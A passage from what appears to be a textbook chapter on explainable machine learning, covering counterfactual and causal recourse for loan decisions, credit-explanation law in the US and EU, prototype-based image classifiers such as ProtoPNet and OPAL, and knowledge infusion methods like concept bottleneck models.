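Here xₐ describes the person after action a and its effects. Calculating xₐ requires a causal model written as equations. An analyst first uses the person's actual data to infer the background factors that the equations leave out, then sets the features that the action changes, and then recalculates the features that depend on them.

Suppose that a high income eventually leads to a long credit history, because banks offer high earners credit cards. The counterfactual for C lists two changes, which overstates the effort, because C only needs to get a better-paid job and the history will follow. Following a counterfactual can also lower the score. Suppose A could build a history only by taking out another loan, and the lender subtracts the repayments from A's income, which then counts as low. A would follow the advice and end up with a score of 10, half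 the previous score.

Causal recourse is the right target if the purpose is advice, but it requires a causal model, which lenders rarely have. Karimi and colleagues later showed that nobody can guarantee recourse without knowing the causal model's true equations, and proposed actions that succeed with high probability. An ordinary counterfactual is enough for someone who wants to understand or contest a past decision, because it correctly describes what the lender's decision model would have done with a different file.

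### Adversarial examples and retrained models

Searching for a counterfactual is almost the same as searching for an adversarial example. Wachter and colleagues note that DeepFool, a well-known attack on image classifiers, looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, which they call a counterfactual by another name. Developers can therefore reuse fast algorithms from research on attacks to find counterfactuals.

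Adversarial attacks usually change many pixels by tiny amounts, and a person may see no difference between the two images. Wachter and colleagues suggest that these attacks work because the altered images lie slightly outside the range of real images. In their view, describing a possible world is at least as important for a counterfactual as being close to the original. They did not consider the counterfactual method reliable for images without further research.

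In tabular data, a genuine change and a faked one can be exactly the same input. The loan model would give A 70 points for a long history whether A had built it up over ten years or invented it. Whether the change counts as recourse or fraud depends on facts outside the model. The lender has a reason to keep counterfactuals vague if applicants can easily fake the features.

Even an applicant who honestly follows the advice may find that the model has changed by the time they reapply. Wachter and colleagues promise only advice based on the current model. Suppose A spends several years building a long history while the lender retrains the model on new data, and the bonus for combining a high income with a long history falls from 40 points to 15. A now scores 45, and the lender refuses the application again. If A had also cleared the missed payment, the score would be 65.

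The closest counterfactual is especially vulnerable to such changes in the model because it tends to lie just past the decision boundary. In 2021, Sohini Upadhyay and colleagues proposed a method for finding counterfactuals that would still work after the most damaging small shift in the model's parameters. These usually require a larger change. A, for example, would have had to clear a missed payment, which the old model did not require. A lender could instead promise to honour its counterfactuals for a fixed period, but it would then have to approve some applicants whom the new model rates as too risky.

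### Five types of counterfactual

All of these methods assume roughly the same definition of a counterfactual. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) started from nine properties one might want in an explanation and worked out which combinations are possible. They found five types of explanation, which give either necessary reasons, features of the case that would have to be absent for the decision to change, or sufficient reasons, features whose presence would change it. Some types are global and apply to a whole class of decisions, while others are local. The table lists only the smallest sets of features that meet these definitions for the two refused applicants.

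| Type | What it identifies | Applicant A | Applicant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Values without which nobody is refused | none | none |
| Sceptical necessary | The applicant's own values, if replacing them always brings approval | short history | low income and short history |
| Global sufficient | Values that bring approval to anyone who has them | high income and long history | high income and long history |
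| Sceptical sufficient | The same guarantee, using only values that the applicant lacks | none | high income and long history |
| Credulous sufficient | New values that bring approval to this applicant | long history | high income and long history |

The empty cell for A under "sceptical sufficient" illustrates one of their impossibility theorems. No method can always find an answer, use only values that the applicant lacks, and guarantee that those values change the decision for everyone. Applicant A would be approved with a long history, but only because A already has a high income. The same change would not work for an applicant with a low income.

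With yes-or-no features, the sceptical necessary and credulous sufficient reasons describe the same change, the first by giving the current values and the second by giving their replacements. They can differ when a feature has more than two values. Amgoud and Cooper use a toy model that recommends an outing based on the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. For a freezing day and a friend who likes reading, it recommends the cinema. If the friend liked skiing, it would recommend the mountains, so skiing is a credulous sufficient reason. If the friend liked climbing, it would still recommend the cinema. There is no sceptical necessary reason, because replacing the friend's activity, the temperature or both does not always change the recommendation.

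Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods produce credulous sufficient reasons, including every method that picks the closest input with a different decision. This type is popular because it always exists when the model can return more than one decision, but it gives the weakest guarantee. Amgoud and Cooper think necessary reasons would suit people better because such reasons are shorter and fewer, but they infer this from research on human preferences and did not test it on users.

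### Principal reasons in American credit law

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires American lenders to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons for the decision. Saying that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary suggests giving no more than four reasons, and one method it describes for finding them is to pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average. This method produces attributions, not counterfactuals, so a notice to A could list the missed payment even though it made no difference to the decision.

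In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders that the duty also applies when they use complex algorithms. The agency withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2025) lists another withdrawn circular, from 2023, which warned lenders not to tick reasons on a sample form if those were not the real reasons. Withdrawing guidance does not change the regulation it interprets.

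The CFPB has since amended Regulation B itself, effective 21 July 2026. The law firm Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three principal changes: removing the provisions on disparate impact (liability for neutral rules that disadvantage a protected group), narrowing the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricting some special lending programmes. None of these changes concerns the duty to state principal reasons, so that duty appears to stand, but lenders no longer have the CFPB's circular on how it applies to complex models.

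Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan criticised counterfactuals and principal reasons together in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). Both pick out a few features from many, and both depend on assumptions that are easy to miss:

- A change in a feature corresponds to a clear action. "A longer credit history" is not something that A can simply do.
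- The data alone can show which changes are comparable. The spread of incomes among applicants does not reveal how hard a pay rise would be for A.
- The features matter only for this decision. Changing jobs to get a loan could affect A's health insurance or family life.
- The model is stable, more of a good thing never hurts, and the outcome is a plain yes or no. Real lenders also vary the interest rate.

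A lender could choose more useful explanations if it knew more about each applicant's life. But it would have to collect more personal data and decide on the applicant's behalf which options are realistic. That is hard to reconcile with respecting people's autonomy. Detailed explanations would also reveal more of a model that the lender wants to keep secret. These objections are strong against treating a counterfactual as advice, but much weaker against using it as grounds for contesting a decision, because the applicant then mainly needs to know which fact to dispute.

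### The right to an explanation in the European Union

Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, contained no binding right to an explanation. They proposed counterfactuals as explanations that companies could provide anyway. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since held, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), that people have such a right under Article 15(1)(h), which entitles them to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision.

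The case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing too low. But the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. It said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight in the calculation. An expert for the Viennese court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the formula, her value for each factor and a list of other scores for comparison.

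The Court of Justice instead required a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. It held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this standard. It added that the Viennese court could find it sufficient for the company to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have changed the result.

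This remark comes close to endorsing counterfactuals, but it permits rather than requires them. A single closest counterfactual may also be too little. Under the judgment, people must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and the Court's unofficial press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must be able to understand how the company used them. If A learns only that a long history would have brought approval, A won't know that the lender also considered income and the missed payment. A short list of variations would be better: approval with a long history, refusal even without the missed payment, and refusal with a low income.

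A company that withholds an explanation to protect trade secrets must give the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see. The right to an explanation covers only decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. However, the law firm Arthur Cox notes that a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA interpreted this broadly. Under the ruling, a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

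Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk uses in Annex III, including assessing people's creditworthiness. Someone who suffers a significant adverse effect can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right, and it does not mention counterfactuals.

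It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, did not move it. The amendments do not postpone Article 86 by name, but under the amended text from the European Union, the rules that classify the Annex III uses as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, so it is doubtful whether a refused applicant can rely on Article 86 before then. Systems already in use by that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender that keeps its old credit model may therefore owe A an explanation under the GDPR but not under the AI Act.

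## Explaining by similar cases: prototypes and criticisms

A counterfactual changes A's own file. A lender could instead show A the files of other applicants and the decision each applicant received. Experts often reason this way. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, cite research on firefighters, who use examples to make complex decisions. Radiologists compare a suspected tumour with typical images of tumours.

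*Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) distinguishes between explanations that select features and explanations that select records. A complete record keeps its features together, so a reader can see a high income next to a short history without calculating an interaction. This is especially useful for images, where a pixel means nothing by itself. But the reader has to work out which features matter.

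### Which cases to show

Methods that explain by example choose their cases in different ways, and the choice determines what the cases can show.

| Cases shown | Question they answer |
|---|---|
| Prototypes of a dataset | What do typical cases look like? |
| Prototypes inside a model | Which learned examples does the model compare this input with? |
| Nearest neighbours | Which known cases are most similar to this one? |
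| Influential training examples | Which training cases would change this prediction if the developer left them out? |

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier predicts the most common outcome among the k training cases closest to the input. Showing those cases reveals the whole calculation except the distance measure. For any other model, neighbours are added post hoc and may contradict the prediction. In the loan table, every applicant has three neighbours who differ in one feature. Two of A's neighbours were refused and one was approved, so a majority vote would refuse A, as the lender did. But each of the two approved applicants also has two refused neighbours and one approved, so the vote would wrongly refuse them both.

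A single neighbour can't explain A's refusal either. With features listed in the order income, history and missed payment, A is (1,0,1). The lender refused (0,0,1), who differs from A only in income, and approved (1,1,1), who differs from A only in history. On its own, the refused neighbour makes A's refusal look consistent, while the approved one makes it look arbitrary. Together they show that a lower income would have made no difference and a long history would have, but the approved neighbour is simply A's counterfactual.

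Influential examples depend on how the model learned. The direct way to measure a training case's influence is to retrain the model without it, which is too expensive to repeat for every case in a large dataset. Influence functions, which come from statistics and which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. If a model has n training cases, removing case z changes the error on a new case t by approximately

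(1/n) × ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where ∇L is the slope of a case's error with respect to the model's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error. A positive result means that z helped the model with t.

Suppose a simple model predicts A's chance of repayment as the repayment rate among ten past borrowers with A's features, four of whom repaid. Leaving out one who defaulted raises the prediction from 40% to 44.4%. The influence function gives 44.0% because it is a linear approximation. The error can be much larger for deep networks. An influential case also may not resemble the new one, since a single extreme point can tilt a whole regression line. Influence is therefore more useful to a developer looking for bad training data than to an applicant looking for a similar past case.

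### Choosing prototypes and criticisms with MMD-critic

Prototypes summarise a dataset, but people tend to over-generalise from typical examples. Kim and colleagues therefore add criticisms, which are cases that the prototypes represent badly. Their method, MMD-critic, needs a kernel k, a function that measures the similarity of two cases. It then compares n data points x with m prototypes z by their squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

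MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

where each sum runs over all pairs. The first term depends only on the data. The second lowers the discrepancy when the prototypes are similar to many data points, and the third raises it when they are similar to each other. The method has four steps:

1. The analyst decides how many prototypes and criticisms to show.
2. Starting with no prototypes, the algorithm adds the data point that gives the lowest discrepancy, and repeats this until it has enough.
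3. For every remaining point, it computes the witness function, which is the point's average similarity to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. A positive value means that the prototypes under-represent this kind of case.
4. It picks criticisms one at a time, favouring points where the witness function is far from zero in either direction. A term based on a determinant, log det K, rewards variety among them.

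We can apply this to the six refused applicants, using a kernel that equals 1 for identical applicants and halves with each feature that differs. The most central applicants are C, at (0,0,0), and the applicant at (0,0,1). Each differs from the other five by a total of 7 features, compared with 9 for each of the remaining four applicants. The two tie for first prototype, and we choose C, which gives a discrepancy of 0.46.

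| Refused applicant | Total distance from the other five | Witness function, with C as the only prototype | Discrepancy with this applicant as second prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,1) | 7 | 0 | 0.21 |
| (1,0,0) | 9 | −0.06 | 0.27 |
| (1,0,1), applicant A | 9 | +0.19 | 0.15 |
| (0,1,0) | 9 | −0.06 | 0.27 |
| (0,1,1) | 9 | +0.19 | 0.15 |

A can be the criticism, tied with (0,1,1), if the analyst asks for one prototype and one criticism, but it can be the second prototype if the analyst asks for two. So whether A counts as typical or atypical depends on how many prototypes the analyst asks for.

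The calculation uses the model's decisions only to pick out the refused applicants. C represents that group well, but we can't tell from C's file that a short history is enough for refusal. The criticisms may not be near the decision boundary, whereas those in the survey by Islam and colleagues are. The survey's prototypes were the customers with the lowest and highest credit scores in its table, so they were extreme rather than central cases.

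An analyst can make the choice of prototypes and criticisms depend on the model through the kernel, which measures similarity between examples. For instance, *MMDCritic* in the Python library Xplique can measure similarity in a network's internal representation of the data. Methods also differ in whether they choose criticisms from both positive and negative values of the witness function. A large negative value marks a region that the prototypes over-represent, so a criticism from there may look quite similar to a prototype. *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* (2020) uses only the largest positive values.

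Adding one prototype at a time achieves at least 63% of the largest possible reduction in discrepancy if the kernel meets strict conditions. *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Jitkrittum, 2017), a presentation of the method, limits the similarity of any two different cases to 1/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3) of a case's similarity to itself, where n is the number of cases. This limit is 1/273 for the six refused applicants and about one in a billion for 1,000 cases. A kernel that satisfies it treats all different cases as almost completely unlike, so the guarantee rarely applies to the kernels that analysts would want to use. The search can still work well without the guarantee, and it finds the best pair in the loan example.

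Kim and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which four people assigned photographs of animals to one of six related groups, such as types of fox. Each person saw a different kind of summary in each part of the study and answered 18 scored questions.

| Examples shown for each group | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
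| Random sample of the same size | 55% | 1.31 |
| All images | 56% | 1.86 |

The gap between chosen examples and random ones is large, but four participants are too few to establish that criticisms add anything to prototypes. Participants also had to recognise groups of animals rather than predict what a model would do.

A later method, *SPOT* (2021), chooses prototypes using optimal transport, which measures how far one distribution must move to match another. A classifier that used its prototypes was more accurate than one that used MMD-critic's for every number of prototypes tested, and selection on the ImageNet photographs took 55 seconds instead of 711. Other methods still use MMD-critic as a component. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) used it to check how close altered images came to typical members of a class, and *TraNCE* (2025) uses it to find example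 images for the concepts that an image network has learned.

### Prototypes inside a network: ProtoPNet

MMD-critic's prototypes play no part in a model's predictions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built prototypes into an image classifier called ProtoPNet, so that the comparison with them produces the prediction. Their main test was CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. The network classifies a photograph as follows:

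1. An ordinary convolutional network turns the image into a 7 × 7 grid, with a list of a few hundred numbers (a vector) for each of the 49 patches.
2. The model compares every patch with every prototype, which is a vector of the same length. There are ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in total. If d is the distance between two vectors, their similarity is log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the result finite. A squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.7, and 0.01 gives about 4.6.
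3. For each prototype, the model keeps only the highest similarity among the 49 patches.
4. For each species, it multiplies these similarities by learned weights and adds them up. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

In one example, a bird's head had a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype for a red-bellied woodpecker's head, and its wing had a similarity of 4.392 to a wing prototype. Together with the other similarities, these gave the red-bellied woodpecker, the correct species, the highest total.

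Training has three stages. First, the network and the prototypes learn together. The training objective penalises wrong predictions, pulls each image towards at least one prototype of its own species and pushes it away from those of other species. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training image of the same species, so that each prototype corresponds to a real piece of a photograph that the model can display. Chen and colleagues prove that projection does not change a correct and sufficiently confident prediction if the prototypes move only a little. The last stage adjusts the weights between prototypes and species, pushing those that link a species to other species' prototypes towards zero, so that the model rarely classifies a bird as one species because it does not look like another.

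With six base networks, ProtoPNet's accuracy on cropped photographs was between 76.1% and 80.2%. The same networks without prototypes reached 74.6% to 82.3%, and the largest loss from adding prototypes was 3.5 percentage points. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets together raised accuracy to 84.8% but tripled the number of prototypes to inspect.

### What the network counts as similar

The weighted sum in ProtoPNet is easy to follow, but the distances in it come from an ordinary convolutional network, so a viewer sees two image patches and has to guess what makes them similar. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether patches that ProtoPNet rates as similar also look similar to people, and whether patches that look similar to people are also rated as similar by ProtoPNet.

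In their first experiment, they added noise too faint for a person to notice, so that the network would match a prototype to the wrong part of the bird. In one case, a prototype of a head matched a bird's stomach. They tried this with the five best-matching prototypes for each of 200 correctly classified photographs, and counted a photograph as a success if at least one match moved. They succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with one base network and 93.0% with another. Training the networks to resist such noise cut these rates to 34% and 27%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%.

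That experiment required a deliberate attack, to which nearly all image networks are vulnerable. The second used ordinary file compression. Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on photographs of 200 bird species, with the photographs of 100 species heavily compressed as JPEGs. The compressed photographs looked almost unchanged to a person. Accuracy was 80–82% on test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but only 45–50% on the originals. The networks had partly learned to recognise compression, while the prototypes they displayed looked like normal pieces of birds. This result is more worrying because medical images from different hospitals could differ in a similar way. Compressing training images at random largely solved this problem, but a developer would have to suspect it first.

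*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested several types of explanation, including prototypes, in 19 online studies with 50 participants each. Two of the models, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, used prototypes, which ProtoTree arranges in a decision tree. Participants saw bird photographs without species names, so they had to rely on the explanations.

| Task | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|
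| Correct predictions that participants judged correct | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions that participants judged correct | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Picking the right prediction out of four (chance: 25%) | 54.5% | 33.8% |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. Confusion about decision trees does not seem to explain the poor results for ProtoTree, since participants answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple tree correctly.

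Participants also rated how similar each pair of patches looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the model's scores was only 0.06. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52 in two tasks, and neither was statistically significant. The reported p-values (0.49 and 0.12) match what correlations of this size would give with ten data points, so the ProtoPNet figures are weak evidence. The ProtoTree figure and participants' acceptance of wrong predictions are better evidence that people judge similarity differently from the model. However, the participants weren't bird experts, and the researchers had simplified the explanations considerably. With ProtoTree, for example, participants saw the model's earlier decisions and had to make only the last two.

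### Repairs

*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers on models of this type, 42 of them about images. Several of the papers it discusses describe attempts to bring the displayed similarity closer to the one the model uses.

| Problem | Proposed repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| One patch can show several things at once | ProtoConcepts shows several patches for each prototype | The viewer still has to guess what the patches have in common |
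| A match does not reveal whether colour or shape mattered | LucidPPN separates colour from shape and texture | Shape and texture are still combined |
| The highlighted region may not be the one that produced the score | ProtoPFaith replaces the highlighting with Shapley values for pixels | The analyst has to choose a value function |
| Patches that the model matches look different to people | PIP-Net first trains the network, without labels, to give matching patches similar vectors | The prototypes have no names or descriptions |
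| Prototypes capture the background or another misleading cue | ProtoPDebug lets people flag bad prototypes and discourages the model from relearning them | Mistaken or malicious feedback can make the model worse |

The problem with highlighting is that a patch vector can depend on parts of the image outside the patch. Researchers can test for this by altering the background and measuring whether the prototype's score changes.

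Another approach explains a model's prototypes without changing the model. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) alters image characteristics such as colour and shape, and measures how much the similarity to a prototype changes. This can add a testable reason to the explanation, for example that one head looks like another mostly because of its colour.

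Prototypes can also expose a misleading cue if it is visible, which the JPEG compression was not. Elhadri and colleagues describe an application in which PIP-Net learned to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. One of its prototypes showed a coloured patch that appeared only in photographs of benign lesions, which a doctor looking through the prototypes could notice at once.

### Recent prototype models

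Prototype models can now be at least as accurate as similar networks without prototypes. Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, compare their model with eight earlier ones, using the same small base network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, as the reference. OPAL had the highest accuracy on four of five image datasets and came third on the fifth, a set of car photographs.

| Model | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|
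| ConvNeXt-Tiny without prototypes | 84.2% | 87.8% |
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 86.1% |
| PIP-Net | 84.3% | 88.2% |
| LucidPPN | 81.5% | 91.6% |
| TesNet | 84.6% | 92.6% |
| OPAL | 85.6% | 90.3% |

OPAL assigns five outputs to each class, or 1,000 for the 200 bird species. At every location in the image, the activations of all outputs sum to 1, so a patch that strongly activates one output can activate the others only weakly. The model keeps each output's highest activation and in effect predicts the class whose five outputs have the largest sum. Training takes a single stage, without projection.

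The drawback of this simplicity is that the example patches OPAL displays don't enter its calculation, although the highlighted part of the new image does. ProtoPNet's prototypes are vectors from real training patches, and the model computes its distances from them. OPAL's prototypes are fixed directions in an abstract space, and its example patches are images that activate the same output. Chen and colleagues criticised other networks on similar grounds, because prototypes found afterwards by looking for strong activations take no part in the computation.

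OPAL's accuracy gains also depend on the baseline. Across nine base networks and five datasets, OPAL matched or improved on the plain network in 39 of 45 cases. But when trained without prototypes, the larger ConvNeXt-Base did worse than ConvNeXt-Tiny on both birds and cars, which suggests that the training procedure did not suit it. *DINO-QPM* (2026) reports a stronger baseline. A linear classifier on top of an unmodified DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, reached 87.9% on birds and 91.7% on cars, compared with 86.9% and 91.4% for OPAL's best results with any base network.

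Other recent work focuses more on prototype quality. *Diverse by Design* (2026) presents DAPL, a model whose structure forces its prototypes to differ from each other. It reaches 81.69% on birds, with scores of 0.596 for coverage and 0.427 for diversity. Such scores are hard to compare between papers because, as Elhadri and colleagues point out, the field has no agreed way to evaluate prototypes. On bird images, OPAL came second among prototype models for consistency and stability. These measures can show that a prototype consistently matches the same part of the bird, but a viewer still can't tell whether the model responds to that part's colour, shape or something too faint to see.

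## Explaining in the terms of a field: knowledge infusion

Knowledge infusion puts the terms of a field, or rules that use them, into a model or its explanation. Birdwatchers use terms such as "red crown" and "hooked beak", and radiologists talk about bone spurs rather than pixels. A prototype can show which part of a bird a network matched, but it doesn't name that part.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trace this need to a mismatch between two spaces. A model computes in a space whose axes are input features, such as pixels, and internal activations. People think in a space whose axes are concepts such as "striped" or "curly". An interpretation is a function from the model's space to the human one. With a list of pixel scores, the viewer has to do that translation.

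People may misjudge what a network relies on when they read a saliency map, which highlights the pixels with the highest scores. Kim and colleagues trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, then tested each network without captions to measure how much it relied on the picture. Fifty crowd workers looked at saliency maps and rated how much the picture and the caption mattered. They identified the more important one only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The errors may have come from the maps themselves rather than from how the workers read them.

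Tables of data can have the same problem. A customer may learn that "current actual UPB" added 0.36 to a predicted risk of default without knowing that UPB means unpaid principal balance or why a lender cares about it.

### Where the knowledge enters

Knowledge infusion goes back to expert systems such as MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics using rules from doctors. Around 1990, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik combined rules with learning in knowledge-based neural networks. Their method turns each rule into part of a network and trains the network on data, and this training can correct the rules. The rule "approve if the income is high and the history is long" would become a unit with a weight of 4 on each input and a threshold of 6. The unit outputs 0.88 for an applicant with both features and 0.12 for an applicant with only one.

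Amit Sheth, Manas Gaur and colleagues use the term "knowledge-infused learning" for adding outside knowledge, especially knowledge graphs, to deep learning. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as the link "is evidence of" from "missed payment" to "poor repayment record". In shallow infusion, the graph supplies extra inputs. In semi-deep infusion, it guides the network's attention or constrains its training, and in deep infusion, it alters the hidden layers as they learn. Islam and colleagues describe a version that uses the graph to measure what information the learned features have lost and supervises training with the result.

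Methods differ in where the knowledge enters and in what an expert has to provide.

| Where knowledge enters | Method | What the expert provides |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Grouping features under the five Cs of credit | A category for each feature |
| Training objective | Explanation penalties, monotonic constraints | Features that should not matter, or the direction of an effect |
| Architecture | Concept bottleneck models | Concept labels for the training cases |
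| Explanation afterwards | Concept activation vectors | Examples of each concept |

### Inputs: the five Cs of credit

Credit analysts traditionally judge borrowers by character (reputation), capacity (earnings), capital, collateral and economic conditions. In *Infusing domain knowledge in AI-based "black box" models for better explainability*, Islam, Eberle and colleagues (2019) used these five Cs to choose the inputs of a mortgage model. They collected the features used in 33 research papers on mortgage default and searched for combinations that appeared in at least 5% of them. Of the 231 combinations with eight features, 25 had at least one feature for each C. They then trained five kinds of model on Freddie Mac loans, once with 30 features and once with each of the 25 smaller sets.

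| Model | Accuracy, before and after | Precision, before and after | Recall, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.999, 0.999 | 0.845, 0.794 | 0.831, 0.847 |
| Support vector machine | 0.997, 0.997 | 0.356, 0.310 | 0.881, 0.763 |
| Random forest | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 0.982 | 0.831, 0.932 |
| Extra trees | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 0.979 | 0.831, 0.797 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.999 or above in both | 0.932, 0.966 | 0.932, 0.949 |

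Precision is the share of predicted defaults that were real, and recall is the share of real defaults that the model caught. The unchanged accuracy means little, because only 198 of the 113,130 loans defaulted and a model that never predicted default would be 99.8% accurate. Judging from the recall figures, the test data contained about 59 defaults. With the smaller feature set, the neural network caught one more of them, the random forest six more and the support vector machine seven fewer. The "after" figures also come from the best of 25 feature sets, apparently chosen on the same test data, which gives them an advantage. The study shows that a short list of familiar features can do about as well as a long one, but not that the five Cs improve prediction.

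The models still received ordinary features such as the credit score and did not use the Cs in their calculations. Islam and colleagues proposed explaining a prediction by adding up the contributions within each C, but left calculating those contributions to future work.

In the loan model, if income counts as capacity, and credit history and missed payments count as character, adding the Shapley values within each category turns applicant A's +15, −20 and −10 into +15 for capacity and −30 for character. Treating each category as a single player in the Shapley calculation gives the same result here, but the two results can differ when three or more features interact.

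Grouping features is a matter of judgement. Islam and colleagues (2019) put late payments under capacity. With their mapping, A would get +5 for capacity and −20 for character, so income and missed payments together would look like a slight advantage. Grouping can also hide problems when positive and negative contributions cancel. Applicant C has −15 for income, −10 for a short history and +10 for having no missed payment. The last two add up to a character score of zero, so C might conclude that only capacity needs to improve. But a high income alone would raise the total score to 40, and the lender would still refuse.

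### Training objective: penalties and constraints

An expert may know that a model should ignore some part of its input. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, build such knowledge into training. The expert marks irrelevant features in a table A, which contains a 1 if feature d should not matter for case n and a 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

L = −Σ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σ (Aₙd × ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σ θᵢ²

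where y is the correct class, ŷ the predicted probability of each class k, and θ the model's weights. The first term penalises wrong answers and the last keeps the weights small. The middle term penalises the model if a small change in a marked feature would change its output.

To test the penalty, Ross and colleagues added a grey square to a corner of each image in a set of handwritten digits. In the training images, the shade of the square revealed the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right and only 55% of the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level for images without squares. In a simpler task, they had to mark about 5% of the training images to make a network switch from one valid rule to another. They had to mark only 0.2% if every training step included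 some marked images.

The penalty discourages the model from using a feature without forbidding it. Suppose the lender decides that missed payments should not count, and fits the loan model by minimising squared error plus λ times the squared slope for D. The deduction for a missed payment shrinks from 20 points to 20/(1 + 4λ), which is 4 points for λ = 1. Ross and colleagues prefer a soft penalty because experts' markings may be imprecise, and they acknowledge that individual pixels are hard to mark when they have no meaning of their own.

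Sometimes the expert knows the direction of an effect. Ross and colleagues recount the case of a model for prioritising pneumonia patients that had learned that asthma lowers risk. Patients with asthma had received better care, so they had done well in the data. A monotonic constraint rules out such a pattern by requiring that

F(v, x₋ⱼ) ≤ F(v′, x₋ⱼ) whenever v < v′

for every combination of the other features. Popular software for boosted trees enforces this by rejecting any split that would violate it. The loan model already satisfies three such constraints, since income and history never lower the score and a missed payment never raises it.

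However, a constraint cannot supply the missing facts. If asthma appears protective in the data and the constraint forbids this, the fitted effect will usually be zero. The model no longer lowers its risk estimate for patients with asthma, but it still doesn't account for their higher risk.

### Architecture: concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, make a model predict named concepts first and base its final prediction on those alone:

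ŷ = f(g(x))

Here g turns the input x into concept values ĉ, and f turns those values into a prediction. In one application, x is a knee X-ray, the ten concepts include bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and ŷ is the severity of arthritis. In the other, 112 attributes such as wing colour identify one of 200 bird species. There are three ways to train the two parts:

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and f to the true concept values.
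- Sequential training fits g first, and then fits f to the values that g predicts.
- Joint training fits both at once and minimises a weighted sum of the errors in concepts and final predictions.

| Model | X-ray error (root mean square, grades 0–3) | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

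The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on X-rays, but it reduced accuracy on birds by 2 to 7 percentage points. When Koh and colleagues changed the backgrounds behind the birds between training and testing, the bottleneck models misclassified 48–50% of the birds, compared with 63% for the standard network. The bottleneck models probably did better because species with different backgrounds share concepts such as wing colour.

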